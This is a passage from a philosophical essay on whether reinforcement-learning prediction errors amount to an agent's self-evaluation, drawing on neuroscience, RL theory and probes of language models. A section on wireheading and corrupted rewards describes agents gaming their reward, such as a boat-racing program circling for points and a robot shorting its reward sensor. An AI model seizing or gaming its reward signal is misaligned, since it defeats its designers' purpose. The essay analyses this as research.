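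Fear can also return without any new state. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a precursor of TD learning, an animal adds up the predictions of all the cues present and uses the error in the total to correct each prediction. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) point out in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* that the surroundings can be one of these cues. Suppose a tone has a weight of 1 after training, and the experimenter moves the rat to a new box and stops the shocks. The tone and the new box share the negative errors, so their weights fall together until they are 0.5 and −0.5. The total is now 0 and learning stops. The new box has become a safety signal, which protected part of the tone's original association with shock. When the rat goes back to the old box, the tone still predicts half a shock.

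This explains renewal more simply than state splitting does, but it doesn't by itself explain the gradual group, because Gershman's rats stayed in the same box throughout. There may be no sharp distinction between adjusting features and splitting states. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* describes a simulated agent that learned from camera images to turn left in a maze. After the experimenters changed the context and withdrew the larger reward for turning left, the agent kept turning left for 50 trials and then gradually stopped. It resumed abruptly when they restored the first context. A 2025 paper, *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, reports renewal in a similar maze, with white light in the first context and blue light in the second. It attributes renewal to global remapping, in which a network represents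 the same place by a different pattern of activity in each context. If so, a network can develop something like two states without a separate rule for creating them.

A learner that splits a state keeps its old estimate for the conditions in which it was right and starts another for the new conditions, so it doesn't treat the old estimate as mistaken. Gershman and colleagues think the animal is correct to do this, because the experimenter has changed what causes the tones and shocks. The same large error can therefore lead one learner to revise an estimate and another to preserve it. This fits the weaker version of Shea's claim, on which the signal represents only that the expectation differs from the feedback. It is harder to reconcile with the instruction he also attributes to the signal, since an animal that splits the state largely leaves the old expectation alone. Bickhard can accommodate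 splitting more easily. On his view, an anticipation presupposes conditions that the animal doesn't represent, and a new state could be how it begins to represent one of them.

Persistent errors alone don't justify a split, however. Dividing the coin-toss lever into a "paying" and a "non-paying" state would be useless, because the learner couldn't tell which state it was in before pressing. It would need to check whether anything it can observe beforehand predicts the outcome. After ten mushrooms, for example, it might find that gill colour had matched the outcome every time. If the colour were irrelevant, the chance of a perfect match in either direction would be only 1 in 512. A learner that made this comparison would be weighing different explanations of its own errors, which looks more like self-evaluation than anything the TD rule does, but δ would be only the evidence for that assessment.

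### Errors about what comes next

The learner could also detect a poor representation from errors that don't involve reward. If it predicts the next state, it can compute a state prediction error once that state occurs. A simple version is 1 minus the probability the learner gave to the state that occurred. The error is 0.3 if the learner gave that state a 70% chance, and 0.7 if it gave it a 30% chance.

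In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for this signal in the brains of 18 volunteers. Each trial began with the same abstract image. Pressing the left or right button led to one of two further images, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second press led to one of three final images. For the first 80 trials, the experimenters told the volunteers which buttons to press and gave no rewards. They then explained that the final images were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and let the volunteers choose freely for another 80 trials.

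A learner with only δ would have learned nothing in the first session, because every reward was 0 and so was every error. Yet 13 of the 18 volunteers made the better choice on their first free trial, which would happen by chance a little less than 5% of the time. In the brain scans, activity in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex rose with the state prediction error, even in the session without rewards. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, rose with the reward prediction error and showed no effect of the state prediction error.

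A later study that scanned 28 people, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, again found the reward error in the ventral striatum and the state error in the prefrontal cortex. But the two systems may not be fully separate. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), people could either repeat actions that had been rewarded or work out the consequences of each action from what they knew of the task. The error signal in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as people's choices did.

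These findings support Buckner's decision to base his theory on sensory prediction, since people can evidently improve their picture of a task when there is no reward to predict. A state prediction error also more plausibly concerns a representation of the world than δ does, because the volunteers' estimates of what would follow each press could be compared with the true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But the experiment doesn't show anyone revising how they divide a task into states, because the images were easy to tell apart from the start and the volunteers had to learn only how one led to another.

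### Dopamine signals with more than one dimension

The dopamine evidence that Shea relied on for a reward prediction error has also become more complicated. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews research that implicates these errors in much more than learning a cue's value. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists reports of mammalian dopamine neurons that respond to novelty or threat, or whose activity changes with movement.

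*Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which rats received drops of grape or tropical punch drink, which they liked equally. The experimenters sometimes changed the number of drops and sometimes only the flavour. They recorded from 30 neurons that they identified as probably dopaminergic. The neurons showed the usual reward prediction errors when the number of drops changed. They also fired more when only the flavour changed, although the reward was worth the same as before and δ should have been 0.

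No single neuron distinguished a change to grape from a change to punch, but the pattern across all 30 did. It did so only for the drops whose flavour had changed, and only in the early trials after the change, before the rats had learned what to expect. The pattern therefore seems to have reflected the error and not the taste. Stalnaker and colleagues reported a similar result from brain scans of 23 people, who smelled sweet or savoury food odours that they found equally pleasant. When an odour was unexpected, the researchers could identify it from midbrain activity about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. On later trials, they could do no better than guess.

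The researchers note that the recordings don't show whether other brain areas use this information. They cite an experiment by Keiflin and colleagues in which artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons caused the rats to learn about a cue for food. When the food later lost its value, the rats responded less to the cue, which suggests they had learned which food the cue predicted and not just that the cue was good.

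Some of the variety among dopamine neurons may be compatible with the standard formula for δ. In the vector, or feature-specific, model, each neuron computes the part of δ that comes from a few features, and the parts add up to the ordinary δ. Suppose a learner now values white gills at 1 and yellow gills at −1, and attaches no value to the cap. It picks a mushroom, turns it over and sees yellow gills, so δ is 0 + (−1) − 0 = −1. The neuron for gills signals −1, and the neuron for caps signals 0. The model explains why dopamine neurons in mice respond to different things as the mice move through a virtual maze but respond similarly to the reward at the end.

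*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that fit this model, though it adds that they could come from a different visual pathway. According to *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, the brain's diffuse dopamine connections could in principle deliver an error with many parts in a usable form. Nobody has yet shown that the receiving areas use the signal that way.

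An error with many parts would make it easier to assign blame, because the learner could tell which feature had changed its prediction. But it wouldn't identify what the learner had failed to represent. If the learner has no feature for gills when it eats a toxic mushroom, all the neurons receive a share of the blame for the bad outcome, but none of them represents gills. The flavour experiment supports Buckner more, since a signal that reflects which flavour came unexpectedly could guide the revision of a representation in a way that a single number can't. It doesn't refute Shea, whose argument concerns whatever signal compares rewards with expected rewards. But it means that dopamine's part in learning about features is poor evidence that δ alone could produce such learning.

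### Whether a better division is more correct

Splitting "mushroom" by gill colour would benefit the learner, but that doesn't make the old state a misrepresentation. The state occurred only when there was a mushroom, and its value of 0 was the correct average. Similarly, someone who arranges her books by size may be unable to find the one she wants, but she hasn't said anything false about them.

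In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz discusses a way of ranking such divisions taken from work by Ho and colleagues. A division's worth is the expected reward from the best plan that uses it, minus a penalty for using it. For the mushrooms, the best plan earns 0.5 per mushroom if the learner separates the two kinds and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty for turning a mushroom over is 0.1, separating them is worth 0.4, so the learner should do it. If the penalty is 0.6, separating them is worth −0.1, so the learner should go on ignoring the gills. The measure therefore ranks divisions by how useful they are, and a change in the penalty can reverse the ranking even though the yellow-gilled mushrooms remain equally toxic.

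The value error can reveal only divisions that are too coarse, so it is an incomplete guide even to usefulness. Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in the dietary laws, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Suppose a TD learner had her two categories and both kinds of meal were equally rewarding. Its two estimates would be equal and correct, and δ would give it no reason to merge them. The only effect of keeping them separate would be slower learning, since each meal would update only one estimate. Buckner's network does better here, because its small hidden layer pushes it to merge whatever it doesn't need to distinguish.

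A division can be correct or incorrect if it also implies something about how the world works. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that, once the current state and action are known, earlier states don't help predict what happens next. The single mushroom state meets this condition if the two kinds turn up in random order, because a learner that never sees the gills can't use its past meals to predict the next one. But if the toxic kind grows in patches, one bad mushroom makes the next more likely to be bad, and the assumption is false. In Gershman's account of extinction, each state is also a hypothesis about what is causing the tones and shocks, so there is more that it can get right or wrong. On that account, the rat's new state is more correct as well as more useful. It isn't obvious that the features δ trains in a deep network can be correct or incorrect in this way, since training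 favours them for helping to predict reward.

Aronowitz argues that how people divide up their options is partly a matter of what they value. In her example, Hamza always chooses whatever he thinks will help birds most. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes, although he knows that visible coatings protect birds better. Aronowitz says he is ambivalent, because his categories leave birds out, and that he could resolve this by changing either his categories or his explicit values. People would normally say instead that he cares about birds but has divided up his options badly. In the reverse case, Zaid doesn't care about birds but picks up bird-friendly categories from his brother by habit. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will share that intuition.

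Hamza's case is easier to accept without her theory, since he can fail by his own standards just by ignoring something he knows. But if she is right about Zaid, then when a person's categories and rewards don't fit each other, the rewards may be at fault. Neither the TD rule nor training features by δ allows for that, because neither changes the rewards.

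## Whether the standard set by reward is the agent's own

A person can decide that something she enjoyed wasn't worth having, but the TD rule uses every reward as given. δ would be the agent's assessment of itself only if reward were a standard for the agent, and not just a number it receives from outside.

### How learning from reward could give a system goals

One answer appeals to the agent's past. Millikan holds that a heart gets its function from natural selection. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that learning can also create standards of success, and that reinforcement learning gives goals to the system as a whole.

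Functions alone don't amount to goals, since a heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin makes the same point about AlexNet, a network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, that is, from labelled pictures. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency because it learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

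AlexNet learns from labels that specify the answer it should have given, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, and its actions help determine its next state. It can therefore learn to do something unrewarding, such as grinding coffee beans, because of what that leads to. Butlin holds that a system is an agent only if the process that produces its outputs includes learning and is sensitive to this instrumental value. We can then explain what the whole system does by how it contributes to reward over many steps. In Butlin's view, this gives the system a goal, and its actions are better or worse depending on how well they serve that goal.

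The training history matters even if it makes no difference to behaviour. Suppose an engineer uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy all of a reinforcement learner's actions. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own training did not depend on the consequences of its actions.

On Butlin's account, having a goal doesn't depend on computing δ. He thinks systems that only choose among levers are not generally agents, because pressing a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. Yet such a system can compute an error on every press. He counts a system that learns its actions by a Monte Carlo method as an agent, although it computes no TD error. If Butlin is right, reward becomes the agent's standard because of how the agent learns from sequences of actions, and computing δ is only one way to learn from them.

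The standard set by reward applies to the agent's actions, not to its estimates. An agent whose estimates are all far too low may still choose the best action every time and so fully meet its goal. Butlin's account explains how the agent could fail, but showing that an inaccurate estimate is a failure by the agent's own standard would take a further argument.

### Acting for reasons

Some reinforcement learners use a model of their environment to search ahead through the likely results of their actions. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that these systems can act for reasons.

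Suppose a robot can take the left corridor to a parcel worth 1 or the right corridor to one worth 0.6, and it usually goes left. Then it detects that the left door is locked. A robot that searches ahead can switch immediately, because its model no longer predicts a parcel on the left. A robot that stores only a value for each corridor has to make a wasted trip before its estimate for the left falls (to 0.5, if α is 0.5). We would naturally say that the robot that searches ahead had been going left because the parcel was there.

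*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. On this view, the robot with only stored values would not be an agent, although it could be one on Butlin's earlier account.

Searching ahead lets an agent assess its means of getting reward. The first robot can discover that the left corridor is a bad way to get a parcel, or that it predicted the wrong reward for a parcel. But it can't discover that parcels give more reward than they should, because it judges every outcome by the reward.

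### Who chose the reward

An obvious objection to Butlin is that a designer chose the reward, so the standard belongs to the designer. The usual reply is that evolution determined what we find rewarding. Nobody decides that sugar will taste good or that burns will hurt, but we still consider these pleasures and pains our own.

Designers have purposes and evolution doesn't, but this difference only adds a second standard. If a designer wants a program to win races in a game but rewards it with points, the program can score well while doing badly by the designer's purpose. Similarly, a couple who use contraception don't do what sexual pleasure evolved to promote, yet they aren't making a mistake by their own standards. So the origin of a reward is a poor guide to whose standard it is. Human rewards may not all come directly from evolution, and *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli,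 2026) explores the role of conditioning and social learning.

Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* raises a problem that applies to both people and machines. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or because it is wrong about where the cheese is, but it can't knowingly and competently choose them over cheese. Learning won't change this, because it only improves the agent's actions relative to the reward. Sripada accepts that people can become attached to new things. A child who enjoys her father's company at football matches may come to find the team's wins rewarding in themselves. But he thinks innate rewards, such as companionship, direct these attachments.

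Sripada concludes that a reinforcement-learning agent isn't truly responsible for what it does, and that we aren't either if we are reinforcement learners. One can doubt this and still accept that the agent has no way to find its reward mistaken. That doesn't make the reward somebody else's standard, since any evaluation has to start by taking some standard for granted. But a person can question her taste for sugar while taking the value of her health for granted, and later question how much her health should matter, whereas a TD learner always takes its reward for granted.

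### Three accounts of reward

If people are reinforcement learners, it is puzzling that they can criticise their own cravings. The explanation may depend on what plays the role of reward in people. In standard reinforcement learning, reward trains the agent's value estimates and is also what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx doubts that any one thing in people plays both roles, and he compares three accounts.

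According to nativism, reward is the signal that things like food, sex and injury trigger innately. Such signals are simple enough to train value estimates. But if they are also what we ultimately aim at, science and love are only means to them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard behaviour like this, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as a problem and can resist it on reflection. If nativism were true, a craving could conflict with other cravings, but it could not be wrong about anything beyond that.

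On the goal-based view, reward is achieving what we have come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. A person could then criticise her craving for getting in the way of a goal. But if she learned her goals, that learning must already have had a target, which is what the goals were supposed to provide. It is also hard to see how proving a theorem and tasting sugar could play the same role in learning.

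On De Font-Reaulx's own view, evidentialism, innate signals train our estimates, but we try to maximise a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and the signals are only evidence about it. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. She has revised her estimate by inferring something about the doughnut, without receiving a new reward. She can also regard her craving as misleading, much as she can distrust her eyes when she knows she is looking at an optical illusion.

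### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx describes this as a decision process in which a hidden parameter, θ, fixes the basic value of each step. The agent begins with a probability for each hypothesis about θ. After every step it receives an observation, such as a taste, and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the hypotheses that made the observation more likely. It estimates value by averaging the values the hypotheses imply, weighted by their probabilities.

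Suppose an unfamiliar cake is either good for the agent, with a basic value of 1, or bad for it, with a basic value of −0.5. Both are equally likely, so the agent estimates the cake's value at 0.25. It gives a good cake a 0.9 probability of tasting sweet and a bad one 0.3. One sweet bite raises the probability that the cake is good to 0.75, and the estimate to 0.625. Then the agent learns that the baker puts enough sugar in every cake to make it sweet. The sweet taste is therefore no longer evidence that the cake is good, and the estimate returns to 0.25. An ordinary TD learner has no way to give a reward less weight because of what caused it.

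An ordinary TD learner can still find the correct values if it treats the observation as its reward. According to De Font-Reaulx, it is enough that the signal is unbiased, meaning that the average signal for every step equals that step's basic value. The usual conditions for convergence must also hold, such as a separate estimate for every state. Individual signals can be far from the basic value. If a soup has a basic value of 0.6 and produces a signal of 0.2 or 1 with equal probability, the average is 0.6, and the learner's estimate will converge on that.

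The condition fails if the signal is systematically misleading, like the taste of the calorie-free sweetener. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose target is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Suppose a slice of cake has a basic value of −0.5, but its sweetness always produces a reward of 1. Let α = 0.5, with the estimate starting at 0 and each slice ending the episode.

| Slice | δ | V(cake) afterwards | Distance of V(cake) from −0.5 |
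| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 1.4375 |

As δ shrinks toward 0, the estimate moves further from the basic value. If the soup now always produces a reward of 0.2, the learner's estimate for the soup will settle at 0.2, and the learner will choose the cake although the soup is better for it. A uniform bias would do less harm, because if every meal produced a reward 0.5 above its basic value, both estimates would be wrong but the soup's would still be higher.

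More experience can't help this learner, because the rewards are misleading. But we can call V(cake) mistaken only if something makes health the learner's target. If we extend Buckner's theory to value estimates, it would imply that V(cake) is about whatever the updates bring it closer to, which is the reward for sweetness. The estimate would then be almost exactly right.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and notes that we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. In the learner with the cake, however, sweetness regulates motivation and health does not. Only an observer who had already decided that the learner aims at health would say it has failed. The person who reads the calorie count is different, because information about her health changes what she wants.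 Evidentialism therefore fits her better than it fits a simple TD learner.

Sripada considers a similar hope, that reinforcement learners with different rewards could converge on the right aims, just as people who start with different beliefs can converge on the truth given enough evidence. He replies that reward corresponds to the measure of accuracy by which beliefs count as good, not to a person's initial beliefs, and learning doesn't change that measure. Evidentialism avoids this reply by treating reward signals as evidence, but the agent still always aims at basic value and needs assumptions about which signals are evidence for it. If the agent with the cake never learns about the baker and treats every sweet bite as new evidence, each bite triples the odds that the cake is good, so after four bites the odds are 81 to 1.

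### Wireheading and corrupted rewards

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) treat wireheading as one instance of a wider problem, in which the reward an agent observes in some states differs from the true reward. For example, a program in a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. The cake example has the same structure, with sweetness as the observed reward and health as the true one.

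The error signal δ can't reveal any of this, because it contains only the observed reward. Suppose the robot values cleaning at 0.8 and the shower, which it has never entered, at 0. By its current estimates, it has no reason to go there. If it wanders in three times and gets a reward of 1 each time, its estimate for the shower rises to 0.875 (with α = 0.5), so it now prefers the shower to cleaning.

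Before those visits, the robot's values didn't match its rewards, and it acted on its values. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* therefore calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting the reward. *Reward Function Design* similarly points out that actor-critic agents generally judge complex plans by their learned values, which can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. If the agent's own standard is therefore its values rather than its reward, δ can't measure error against that standard, because δ revises the values to fit the reward.

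De Font-Reaulx thinks that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't wirehead, because it would be producing misleading evidence about its own target. Everitt and colleagues show that this protection is incomplete. They consider an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Even if only two states are corrupt, the agent may be unable to tell which, and the state that looks best may be the worst. They prove that its worst case can be as bad as an ordinary reinforcement learner's. For instance, with ten risky states and rewards between 0.1 and 1, their formula gives a long-run loss of 0.9 per step.

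If there is no limit on which rewards could be corrupt, no agent can do well in every case. For any set of true rewards between 0 and 1, the opposite set (1 − r) could produce the same observations under a different pattern of corruption. The robot can't infer that the shower's reward is the false one, because the shower could be excellent and the rewards for baking cakes corrupt.

Part of the problem, according to Everitt and colleagues, is that an ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. They propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a story or a person's careful evaluation. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and observations from at most one of them are corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1,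 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, it can observe both rewards from each room. If it observes 0 for the first room and 1 for the second from both rooms, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise the observations from both rooms would be corrupt.

The calorie label similarly lets a person learn about the doughnut without tasting it. An agent can therefore discover that a reward was misleading if it has independent evidence and can assume that not too much of it is corrupt. This is much closer to self-criticism than anything the TD rule does, but the agent does it by comparing sources of evidence rather than by computing δ.

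The formal model still does not specify whose standard the agent applies, because its mathematics is the same whether the true reward reflects the designers' aims or the agent's. In the boat race, the true reward is what the designers intended, so an agent that detected the corruption would have learned that it had failed them. De Font-Reaulx cites the same model as a precedent for his own, in which the true reward is what the agent itself aims at.

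### Agents that choose their own goals

If the problem is that someone else sets the reward, an agent might be able to set its own. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that chooses a goal, g, and then gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it. It chooses the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of the TD errors it expects on the way. If its estimates stay fixed in the meantime, these errors add up to:

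U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

Here V(g) is the value the agent can achieve by pursuing the goal, and V̂(g) is its current estimate. Suppose a child could walk across a room, jump onto a roof or hop the length of the garden. The true values are 0.9, 0 and 0.6, and her estimates are 0.9, 0 and 0.2. Walking and jumping onto the roof both score 0, because she already knows that the first is easy and the second impossible. Hopping scores 0.4, so she tries it. Once her estimate rises to 0.6, hopping also scores 0, and she looks for something new.

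Gershman cites an experiment in which most children told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, while children invited to play tended to choose one they had to jump for. He also mentions a man who holds the record for most pubs visited (46,495). People can evidently pursue goals that nobody gave them and that serve no further purpose.

Gershman anticipates the objection that a rule for choosing goals is just a higher-order objective. He answers that his rule is endogenous, meaning that the goals it selects depend on features of the agent, in this case its estimates. But a teacher who tells all her pupils to practise whatever they are worst at gives them different tasks, and the rule is still hers. Sripada similarly argues that if agents learn their own reward functions, something must specify in advance which reward functions count as better. Gershman's agent can abandon a goal because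 it no longer expects to be surprised, but not because it has concluded that the goal was never worth pursuing.

U(g) is also just the value error, which a learner can't compute. Gershman acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm. Even if an agent could estimate its own errors, it would seek out goals it had undervalued and avoid those it had overvalued, because pursuing the overvalued ones would lead to disappointment. Gershman relates this to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. An agent that wanted to know whether it was wrong would be as interested in its overestimates as in its underestimates.

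### Whether one number can express a reason

All these agents still measure success by a single quantity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the assumption that reward maximisation can express every goal. It relies on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which works out the conditions under which reward maximisation can do so. Preferences must satisfy five axioms, including completeness, which requires that the agent either prefer one of any two outcomes to the other or be indifferent between them.

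Some people can't rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, and they needn't be indifferent between them. If the walk and the breakfast were exactly equal in value, a slightly better view would make the walk preferable, but these people may still be unable to rank the two. A learner that values both at 0.7 will choose the walk as soon as its estimate of the walk's value rises to 0.71. If a person really has values that can't be ranked, no reward function can fully express her standard.

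Abel and colleagues suggest being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Richer descriptions would allow an agent to have a wider range of standards, but they wouldn't make a standard the agent's own, because a designer could specify a list of constraints or an incomplete ranking just as easily as a reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask how reward fits the terms philosophers use to assess actions. They take at face value the textbook description of an agent as maximising its own reward, and so treat the reward as the agent's self-interest. They do this for illustration and don't argue for it.

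A positive reward could be a reason for an action, and a negative reward a reason against it. But an action usually has several reasons for and against it, and they differ in kind. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant now but bad for one's health. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that such reasons are just numbers that can always be added up. They also consider treating reward as a measure of how good an action is, but this raises the same difficulty, because an action could then be good or bad in only one respect.

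Combining the reasons into one number makes it harder to find a mistake in them. Suppose the pleasure of a cigarette counts for 0.3 and the harm for −0.8, so the total is −0.5. If a smoker learns that the harm is only half as great, she can change −0.8 to −0.4 and get a new total of −0.1. A learner that receives only the total can't correct it until it smokes again and gets a different reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik suggest representing morality by a separate reward function. If a lie earned 1 for self-interest and −1 for morality, the agent would have a standard for criticising something it otherwise wanted. The second function adds something new, because the agent could register a conflict between its standards. But the conflict wouldn't show that either reward was mistaken, since the lie might be both in the agent's interest and morally wrong. If the agent computed a δ for each function,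 it would treat that function's reward as given.

They also say that an action is fitting for an agent if it belongs to the policy that maximises reward. Yet in their own example, donating to Doctors Without Borders is fitting if the donor does it because people are dying, but not if the donor does it because most doctors have brown eyes. A policy specifies only what to do in each state, so it can't distinguish two donors who make the same donation for different reasons. An agent that searches ahead could come closer, since it might donate because it predicts that the donation will save lives. But if its reward depended on the doctors' eye colour instead, it would search just as carefully for brown-eyed doctors, and its prediction errors would give it no reason to think it was looking for the wrong thing.

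## Whether an AI system or its training procedure computes the error

An agent can do its own learning even when a designer chooses its reward, but most language models are trained by a separate program that computes their errors and adjusts their weights. This training usually ends before anyone uses the model. If δ is an evaluation at all, it may be the training program's evaluation and not the agent's.

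### Three arrangements

The learner with the light and the tone computes δ after every step and uses it immediately, so an error can affect its next choice.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on human text, and many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights usually stay fixed once people are using the model, so its mistakes no longer produce a training error.

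Some networks adapt even though their weights are fixed. In meta-reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a network's weights over thousands of small tasks, such as finding the better of two levers. The network receives its last action and reward as input. After training, it can find the better of two new levers because its activations, the temporary states of its units, record what has happened so far.

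| Arrangement | What computes the error | What the error changes | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD learner | The learner's own program | Stored estimates | After every step |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | A separate training program | The model's weights | During training only |
| Network that adapts through its activations | The network, if anything does | Its later activations | While it acts |

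The line between an agent and its training program depends partly on how developers package the software. A programmer also wrote the TD learner's update rule, and a developer could keep a language model's training program running while people used the model. The model and its training program together would then be a learner of the first kind. It matters more whether an error can still affect what the system does while it is acting, and an error from a training run that ended last year can't.

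### Training with a critic and without one

Even during training, some methods never compute δ, but actor-critic methods can. In these methods, the language model is the actor, and a critic estimates the chance that its unfinished answer will turn out right. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ = 1. The critic estimates 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first paragraph and 0.2 after the second, and the final answer is wrong. The errors are 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, then 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and finally 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. A program that used these one-step errors would make the first paragraph more likely and the second less likely, and would also correct the critic's estimates. Developers normally discard the critic after training, so the model people use contains neither the critic's estimates nor the process that corrected them.

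Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training models to reason, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 and the others score −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The score applies to the whole answer, so a good first paragraph in a wrong answer also gets −0.25. If all four answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

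Shea's argument doesn't apply to these scores. The error signal he describes is about a stored expectation, but the average of 0.25 only describes four answers, and the program doesn't use it again. So there is no estimate that the score could represent as differing from the feedback.

One could look for an estimate in the model's own probabilities. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, point out that the best policy in one idealised form of reinforcement learning satisfies

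log π(a) = (Q(a) − V) / τ

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is the value of taking it, V is the value of the present state, and τ sets how random the choices are. If two ways of continuing an answer have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their values differ by τ × log 4, or about 1.39τ. But adding 10 to V and to every Q(a) would leave the probabilities unchanged, so they could show which continuation has the higher value but not whether either value is high.

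### Value signals inside trained models

Xu and colleagues offer the formula only as motivation, and also looked for value signals directly. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether a model's final answer would be right from the model's activations. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. They then switched off the most important 1% in single layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off random neurons left accuracy at 74.6% on average.

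This suggests that the model needs these neurons, but not that it needs them because they carry value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations.

A second probe predicted how much the model's success rate had changed since the previous paragraph, a quantity similar to δ. The researchers measured the success rate by having the model finish its answer several times from the end of each paragraph. In their examples, one neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

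This signal evaluates something different from what δ evaluates in a TD learner. Suppose a slip in the paragraph lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.2. The estimate of 0.7 was right at the time, and the mistake is in the paragraph. A neuron that tracked such drops would register a bad step in the reasoning. Registering a bad step is closer to what people usually mean by noticing a mistake than correcting a value estimate is.

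It is less clear that the model uses the signal. The researchers' program, not the model, used the probe's scores to choose the next step from four candidates. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The improvement suggests that the models contained information about their own reasoning that they weren't fully using.

### A TD-like error in a model with fixed weights

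A network that adapts through its activations must use its errors somehow, but its behaviour may not show how. It could find the better lever by computing δ, by counting wins, or by switching whenever a lever gives no reward, so one has to look inside the network to tell which method it uses.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B, whose weights stayed fixed. They cite earlier work in which simplified networks learned to use TD methods when trained on reinforcement-learning problems, but Llama had learned only to predict text. In the first task, the researchers prompted it to collect points by choosing left or right twice in each episode. The first choice led to an apple or an orange, and only the second could earn points. After seven episodes of random choices, Llama made the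 choices in the other 23 and often found the best strategy. A smaller version, with 8 billion weights, did no better than chance.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into separate features, and compared these features with the δ of a TD learner. The closest match had a correlation of 0.58 with δ, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The feature's activation jumped when Llama reached an unexpected fruit or earned an unexpected number of points. Switching off this feature made Llama earn less and behave less like a TD learner. Llama's behaviour didn't become less like a TD learner's when the researchers switched off the feature in the same layer least related to δ.

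In another task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk around a network of 15 words and had to predict each next word. TD methods can also learn which words tend to come up later in such a walk, and one feature correlated at 0.60 with the errors of one such method. The highest correlation with the next word's improbability, estimated from the transitions so far, was only 0.18. When the researchers switched off the feature closest to the TD error, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

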